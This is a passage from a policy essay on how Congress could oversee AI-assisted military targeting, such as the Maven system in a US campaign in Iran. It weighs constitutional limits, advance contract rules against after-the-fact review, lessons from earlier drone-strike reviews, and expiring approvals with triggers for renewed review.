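The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, and courts have enforced the limits it sets, even during conflicts. In 1799 Congress let the navy seize American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's administration ordered captains to also seize ships sailing from French ports. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a captain liable for following that order, because Congress had authorized only the seizure of ships sailing to French ports. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the court ruled that President George W. Bush's military commissions broke the rules Congress had set for military trials. Congress has also ended operations by cutting off funding, as it did for US combat in Indochina in 1973.

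The more closely an AI rule directs a particular fight, the less likely it is to survive a constitutional challenge. Requirements to test targeting software before use and to keep logs look like ordinary rules for the armed forces. A law requiring a congressional committee to approve each target in Iran would almost certainly go too far, and would also raise a problem under *INS v. Chadha*. Requiring a report after a strike interferes least with command, so a president who refused to provide one would have to rely mainly on secrecy.

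The hardest case would be a ban that applied in an emergency. Suppose Congress prohibited a type of autonomous weapon, and the president decided that only this weapon could stop a missile attack on a US base. Congress could argue that it had decided in advance which weapons the military may use, while the president could argue that no law can prevent the commander from defending troops. An exception for immediate defense would avoid most of this conflict and would weaken the ban little in a campaign of planned strikes.

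Courts might never decide the question. They often avoid disputes over war powers, and members of Congress usually cannot sue just because an official broke a law they voted for. Presidents of both parties have signed NDAAs while saying they considered some provisions unconstitutional. If Trump did that with the AI rules, Pentagon lawyers would decide in practice how far to follow them, and Congress would again have to respond through its power over funding or nominations.

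### Plans for 2027

The incoming chairs have been preparing for a fight over information since the election. Representative Robert Garcia of California, who is likely to lead the House Oversight Committee, told a dozen current and former officials and members of Trump's family to preserve documents. White House counsel Will Scharf replied that Democrats could not compel anything until they took control, according to the Associated Press' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional inquiries* (2026) reported that Scharf also ordered agencies to get White House approval before their employees agree to testify.

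Blumenthal expects to chair the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations and has written to contractors building the new White House ballroom. Raskin expects to chair the House Judiciary Committee. Their announced plans focus on corruption and government contracts, including Pentagon money that went to companies linked to Trump's family. None of the three appears to have announced an inquiry into AI and targeting.

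That work would more naturally fall to Smith and Reed, the likely chairs of the armed services committees. Smith promised in March to seek classified briefings, which is the clearest public sign of what he might do. He could now schedule those briefings himself and back a request with a subpoena. The contracting inquiries could also turn up relevant documents, since some of the same companies supply the Pentagon with AI. Raskin and Blumenthal's letter, for example, names Nvidia, though over alleged corruption.

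The armed services committees probably won't issue their first subpoenas before late January, nearly 11 months after the strike on Minab. Before then, Smith and Reed could ask the companies behind Maven to preserve their logs. Scharf would probably say the request had no legal force, but a company expecting a subpoena in a few weeks would have a good reason to comply.

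## Oversight after deployment compared with rules set before a contract

If the committees obtain Maven's logs in 2027, they will need a standard to judge them by. A log might show that an officer approved a target in 40 seconds, but no law specifies how long an approval should take. Critics often say that Congress oversees military AI too late. This can mean that Congress sets standards too late or that somebody checks compliance too late, and these problems have different solutions.

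### When Congress sets a standard and when somebody checks it

An advance rule is a binding standard that exists before the military buys or uses a system. Officials can check compliance with it before the system goes into use, after a strike, or both. Congress can also write a standard for software already in service and have the Pentagon test the next version against it. That gives four combinations:

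| | Check before use | Check after use |
|---|---|---|
| Standard set before use | Officials review an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 before fielding it | Investigators compare the Minab strike with the law of war's duty to verify targets |
| Standard set after use began | The Pentagon writes a policy under section 1524 of the House bill, then tests the next version of Maven against it | Congress receives the report that Representative Ansari proposed on AI in Iran, then decides how many errors were too many |

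Investigators can find that someone broke a rule only if the rule existed at the time. Otherwise, they can describe what happened, but people will then argue about whether it was acceptable.

A case from car safety shows how much an earlier standard can help. *Congress in the Administrative State* (Brian Feinstein, 2017) describes Congress's response to the discovery that failed Firestone tires had caused more than 100 deaths. In 2000 Congress ordered the federal highway safety agency to build a system by mid-2002 for collecting data on accident claims. The agency fell behind, and members of a House subcommittee criticized its administrator at a hearing in February 2002. The agency finished the first phase nine months later and announced its first recall based on the data in 2004.

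The House members could cite a law and a deadline, but Senator Gillibrand could cite neither when she complained that Hegseth had not ruled out letting AI make final targeting decisions.

### The argument for setting rules first

ARI, the advocacy group that proposed a five-second minimum for decisions to use lethal force, argues that once the military fields a system, "the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed." The full argument for advance rules has five premises:

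- Without an earlier standard, investigators have no breach to find.
- The Pentagon and its suppliers hold the information.
- Engineers have to design logs and stop controls into a system.
- The more the military depends on a system, the more it costs to withdraw it.
- Nobody can reverse a death.

Investigators could find a breach in the strike itself, because the law of war required attackers to verify their targets long before Maven existed. A committee can also investigate lawful conduct, and Congress can then change the law. But the duty to verify covers only what is feasible, and it doesn't specify how old an image may be or how often a model may be wrong. Investigators would therefore have no breach to find in the software or the procedures around it. They could conclude that commanders failed to verify a target that turned out to be a school and still have no basis for saying that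 the software should not have been in service.

Congress may also decline to enforce a standard it has already set. In October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without going through the court Congress had created for such surveillance, according to an essay in E-International Relations. The New York Times revealed the program in 2005. In 2008, Congress expanded the government's surveillance powers and gave immunity to phone companies that might have helped with the program. Spaulding (2008) notes that Congress did this without the information it had requested about the surveillance, partly because members feared looking soft on national security.

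The premise about information has a different weakness: the Pentagon and its suppliers also know more than Congress before they sign a contract. In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (1994), Lupia and McCubbins list three ways for legislators to learn what an agency is doing. They can watch it themselves, which takes a lot of time. They can also rely on the agency's own reports, which may leave out what matters most, or on an outsider, who may have reasons to mislead them. Lupia and McCubbins conclude that legislators can still learn enough if they give the agency or the outsider an incentive to be truthful.

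Before a contract is awarded, the company wants the money and the Pentagon wants the software, so Congress could make the award conditional on their handing over a test report. After deployment, both have what they wanted and can gain from delay. Former Senator Mike DeWine described a similar difficulty in overseeing intelligence agencies: "They answer your questions, but you have to ask the right questions."

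Even with that leverage, Congress might not know how to use the test report. Writing ten years after the September 11 attacks, the political scientist Amy Zegart traced many of the problems in Congress's oversight of intelligence to its own limited expertise and weak budgetary power. A committee whose staff cannot interpret a test report after a strike would have the same difficulty before the contract is awarded.

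Logs and controls are easier to add than the third premise suggests, at least in software. Palantir has reportedly updated Maven since the Minab strike, and could presumably improve its logs with another update. But logs added now would not cover past strikes, and an update cannot add a radio receiver to a munition built without one. A company also cannot easily patch a trained model to make its reasoning clear. ARI would therefore require certification before a contract award, with a standard document listing a model's tests, training data, known failures and appropriate uses.

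ARI argues that the military becomes dependent on programs as they acquire supporters, troops come to rely on them, and doctrine adapts to what they can do. Claude is a partial counterexample, because the Pentagon says it no longer uses the model for war activities. But Hegseth allowed six months to end its use, almost five times as long as the first 38 days of the Iran campaign, and Claude was one replaceable model inside a larger system. Withdrawing Maven itself, which has more than 25,000 accounts, would be much harder.

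Deaths are irreversible, which can count against either approach. Suppose a software fault leads to wrongful strikes on 1 percent of targets, and reviewers take 30 days to find it. At the later pace of strikes in Iran, roughly 350 targets a day, the military would make about 105 wrongful strikes in that time. At the pace of the 2025 Yemen campaign, fewer than 20 targets a day, it would make fewer than six.

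But if new software would cut wrongful strikes from 2 percent of targets to 1 percent, an advance review that delayed it by 30 days in the middle of the Iran campaign would also lead to about 105 avoidable wrongful strikes. The permanence of death is therefore a good reason to finish testing before a war starts, when a delay leads to few deaths, but a weaker reason for a long review during one.

### The same mistaken strike under two contracts

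Suppose a targeting tool identifies a building as a weapons store and recommends it as a target. The tool's data is six years old, and the building is now a clinic, but the tool shows no warning that the data is old. An officer approves the target after 90 seconds, and the strike kills 30 people.

The two versions of this story have the same software, officer and missile but different contracts. In the first, the Pentagon sent the contract's terms to the defense committees before the award. Those terms required the tool to display a warning if its data on a site was more than a year old, and an officer had to explain in writing why it was safe to ignore the warning. The Pentagon had to keep all logs for five years and suspend the tool if the warnings failed. In the second, the contract contained only an any-lawful-use clause, and the committees never saw it.

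| What a committee could do | Terms disclosed before the award | No specific terms, and no disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Why was there no warning, and who accepted the tool in that condition? | Did the military use AI for this strike, and what does the tool do? |
| Prove | The tool failed to meet a specific term, and the logs show that the officer saw no warning | The strike hit a clinic, and perhaps that the data was old |
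| Change | Press the Pentagon to carry out the suspension it agreed to, and strengthen any weak term | Hold a hearing, then try to write a rule for later contracts |

If the committee had the disclosed terms, its first letter could request the log for this target and the results of the tool's acceptance test, and both sides would know that the log should exist. Without the terms, the committee might spend months learning what to request, and the Pentagon might have lawfully deleted the log by then.

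In both versions, the 30 people would be dead, the Pentagon could classify the records or delay its reply, and Executive Order 14438 could slow the company's answer. The committee also could not suspend the tool, because it has no power to veto the Pentagon's decisions.

The committee would lose much of its advantage if the contract terms required only "appropriate" human judgment. If the terms were specific but secret, an inspector general could still find the breach, but the committee would not know to ask about it. Specific terms therefore matter more than disclosure, which mainly saves time and lets the committee know what to look for.

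Officials can also change the terms after a contract is awarded. Brianna Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, notes that the administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions in July 2025 and later demanded their removal. Congress would need to see amendments as well as the original contract. Even then, Rozenshtein argues, only legislation can set limits that last through a change of supplier or president.

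Disclosing contract terms to Congress might discourage an investigation later. If committee members had read weak terms and raised no objection, a hearing on a strike could embarrass them as well as the Pentagon.

### The case for waiting

Early rules are often made with too little knowledge, a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980. People can change a new technology fairly easily, but they don't yet know enough about the harm it will do to justify controls. Once they know, control is slow and expensive. Parson explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that by then many people have an interest in keeping the technology as it is.

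If Congress had written rules for Maven in 2019, it would probably have focused on software that recognizes objects in images. It might have required a numerical confidence score for every output, which suits image software better than a language model that drafts an intelligence report. Definitions also go out of date. Parson notes that as methods advanced, scientists easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research.

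How much Congress needs to know in advance depends on the risk. Parson found that societies have often managed new technologies well when the technologies caused harm in familiar ways. Regulators may know little about a new industrial process, for example, but a lot about the pollutants it releases. Outdated target files are a familiar danger, so Congress could have required software to display each image's date without knowing how language models would develop.

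Predicting how people will respond to a technology is harder. Congress could not have known in 2019 whether officers would check targets less carefully after a year of using Maven. Parson considers this kind of risk especially difficult to control in advance. He also lists AI among technologies defined so loosely that rules for them may cover far too much or too little.

Collingridge answered his dilemma by recommending that people keep alternatives available, choose technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct, and keep monitoring them once they are established. He did not conclude that people should give up on early control. Genus and Stirling argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars often cite the dilemma but neglect his answers to it. For the Pentagon, those answers could mean using several suppliers, making models easy to replace and starting with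 small deployments.

Another argument for later review is that it can save Congress a lot of work. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two kinds of oversight to police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities to look for violations. In a fire-alarm system, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions and complain. The people affected can then do much of the searching, and Congress can concentrate on the problems they find.

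But fire alarms also depend on rules that exist beforehand, so they are an argument for relying on outsiders, not for setting standards late. McCubbins and Schwartz's definition, quoted in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, describes outsiders charging agencies with "violating congressional goals", which requires Congress to have set some goals. It also says outsiders may examine decisions "sometimes in prospect", meaning before they take effect. If the Pentagon published the main safeguards in its AI contracts before signing them, experts could object while the terms were still easy to change.

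Secrecy makes oversight after deployment much harder. *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (Grossman and Simon, 2008) argues that Congress has few outsiders who can raise an alarm about secret intelligence programs, so it often relies on leaks and whistleblowers. Oversight of targeting software has a similar problem. Barakat, who survived the 2019 Barisha strike, could tell the military that it had attacked farm laborers, but he had no way of knowing that Maven had detected their vehicle.

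An alarm may also come very late. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, Congress mostly trusted the intelligence agencies to regulate themselves until the 1970s, when the press reported that the CIA had spied on Americans. The Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976, nearly 30 years after the CIA was founded.

There is decent evidence that later review works when problems are public. Brian Feinstein collected 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies from inspector general reports, GAO lists and newspaper editorials. He checked whether Congress held a hearing on each problem within a year and whether the problem came up again the following year. Problems that received a hearing were 18.5 percent less likely to recur than similar ones that did not.

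Committees choose which problems to investigate, so they may favor those that agencies are already willing to fix. The study accounts for some differences between the cases but cannot rule out this bias. It also provides little evidence about secret programs, whose failures seldom appear in editorials.

Feinstein attributes the effect of hearings to an implied threat that Congress will pass a law if the agency doesn't change. Trump could veto a separate bill on military AI, so a hearing would probably have more effect if the committee could put its demands into the NDAA.

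### What the drone-strike reviews achieved

Congress has tried regular review of individual strikes before. Once a month, aides from the House and Senate intelligence committees went to CIA headquarters to watch videos of recent drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress zooms in on drone killings* (2012). They also read the intelligence behind each strike, and sometimes phone intercepts and the CIA's assessment of who was hit. The monthly meetings seem to have begun in January 2010, according to an account in Airwars' archive.

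Senator Dianne Feinstein, the California Democrat who chaired the Senate committee, had pushed for the reviews, which gave Congress much more information. A former senior CIA official who left in 2009 told the Los Angeles Times that the committees had previously learned of strikes but had never sent staff to watch the videos. Under the new arrangement, the Senate committee also received key details shortly after every strike.

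It is harder to tell whether the reviews changed how the CIA chose its targets. Congressional officials said the reviews had made the agency more careful, but they struggled to name a change. A senior staff member could not recall seeing anything the committees considered inappropriate. This might mean that the CIA was choosing its targets well, that it took more care because it knew people would watch, or that the staff could not recognize a mistake.

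Some evidence supports the last explanation. The same report quoted a staff member who said, "I'm not an imagery analyst", and could only judge whether the CIA's description seemed to match the video. Two of the Republican aides had spent most of their careers on the agriculture committee. The CIA had selected the evidence that the staff saw. Committee members also complained about being denied information, according to another account in Airwars' archive.

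The committees also lacked some of the standards they needed for their review. The Justice Department had written legal opinions on when the government could kill suspected terrorists, and the Senate committee had been asking for them since 2010. In a February 2013 statement, reprinted in *Feinstein Statement on Intelligence Committee Oversight of Targeted Killings* (Goldsmith, 2013), Senator Feinstein said that staff had held 35 monthly review meetings. But until the previous week, the committee had seen only two of the nine opinions it believed existed. It had tried to require their disclosure in its 2012 authorization bill, but the provision was removed before final passage.

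For three years, committee staff could ask whether a strike was lawful but could not read most of the government's explanation of what counted as lawful. The armed services committees would have much the same problem if they got Maven's logs without the rules for approving targets.

The reviews did not settle the larger policy questions either. In "signature strikes," the CIA attacked armed men because their behavior fit a pattern. In 2012 the agency cut back these strikes in Pakistan, but President Barack Obama allowed them in Yemen. Adam Schiff, then a member of the House Intelligence Committee, praised the CIA's care in targeting but was not convinced that everyone killed in signature strikes was a militant. As a senator 14 years later, he introduced the HALO Act.

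This kind of review would be hard to repeat for a large AI-assisted campaign. Spending five minutes on a video of each of the 13,000 targets in Iran would take staff more than 1,000 hours. The videos would show what the missiles hit, but not what the software had recommended or what the officer had seen. Regular reviews are still worth having, but they would need samples, software logs, a written standard and staff who understand targeting.

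The drone reviews also depended heavily on one senator's interest. Congress could avoid this dependence by requiring regular reviews by law and paying for the staff to conduct them.

### Rules that Congress can revise

Congress can set rules before something goes wrong without making them permanent. Parson argues that if governments act before they understand a risk, they must be able to tighten, loosen or change the controls as they learn more. Scientists took a similar approach in the 1970s to recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They paused some experiments while experts assessed the risks, then continued under stricter laboratory rules. This was possible partly because the researchers were a small community and relied on public funding. Congress has a similar advantage with military AI, because the Pentagon is the only US buyer and deals with a fairly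 small number of companies.

Congress could set expiry dates, but their effect depends on whether a permission or a safeguard expires. Under the Senate bill, approval of a system would last three years, so the Pentagon would have to justify continuing to use it. The Beyer-Barrett-Jacobs bill would require AI-generated targets to be checked with a non-AI source, but that requirement would end after five years unless supporters persuaded Congress to renew it. Congress should generally prefer expiring permissions for the riskiest uses, because inaction then leads to another review instead of the loss of a safeguard.

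Congress may renew an expiring permission without reviewing it carefully. When the 2008 surveillance law came up for renewal in December 2012, the Senate rejected amendments that would have given the public more information about the law's effects on privacy, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Congress could require the Pentagon to submit its evidence six months before a permission expires, so that members have time to examine it.

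Provisional approval would let the military use a system on a small scale while gathering evidence. Before granting it, the Pentagon could run the software alongside its targeting staff without showing them the results. This would reveal many of the software's mistakes without affecting any strike. The Pentagon could then allow one command to use the software for certain kinds of targets, with extra human checks.

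The trial would have to be large enough to find serious errors. If software is wrong about 1 percent of targets, a random sample of 300 has only about a 5 percent chance of including no errors. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 targets and find no errors. At four hours per target, that would take 12,000 hours, or about a year's work for six people. That is a reasonable amount of work for software that the military might use on 13,000 targets in a few weeks.

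Congress could also require a new review whenever a particular event occurs:

- the supplier changes the model;
- the military begins using the system in a new region or for a new type of target;
- the number of targets per reviewer rises above the level in the approval;
- there is a credible report that an AI-assisted strike harmed civilians.

Each of these events is easier to verify than a "significant change", a phrase that would let the Pentagon decide whether it needed a review. If the Pentagon had approved a system for 100 targets a day with a specified number of staff, the first day in Iran would have triggered a review.

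Stopping the system at once could endanger troops who rely on it. Congress could let the military keep using it for ten days during a war, with a second person checking each recommendation. After that, the military would have to stop using the system unless a senior official reapproved it in writing and sent the reasons to the defense committees. For a fault that could cause many deaths, such as a model repeatedly identifying hospitals as military bases, the rule should require an immediate stop.

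Someone would also have to adjust the technical limits as the software improves. If Congress did this itself, the rules could quickly become outdated, but if the Pentagon did it, it might loosen them too easily. Congress could let the Pentagon tighten a limit immediately but require 30 days' notice before it loosens one. Congress could also write the basic duties into law, including keeping records, naming an accountable official and being able to suspend the system, because these duties do not depend on predicting which model the military will use in five years.

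The Pentagon would still hold the information needed to tell whether most of these events had occurred. The committees would therefore need regular access to a few details, such as the model versions in use, the number of targets struck each day and the number of people reviewing targets.
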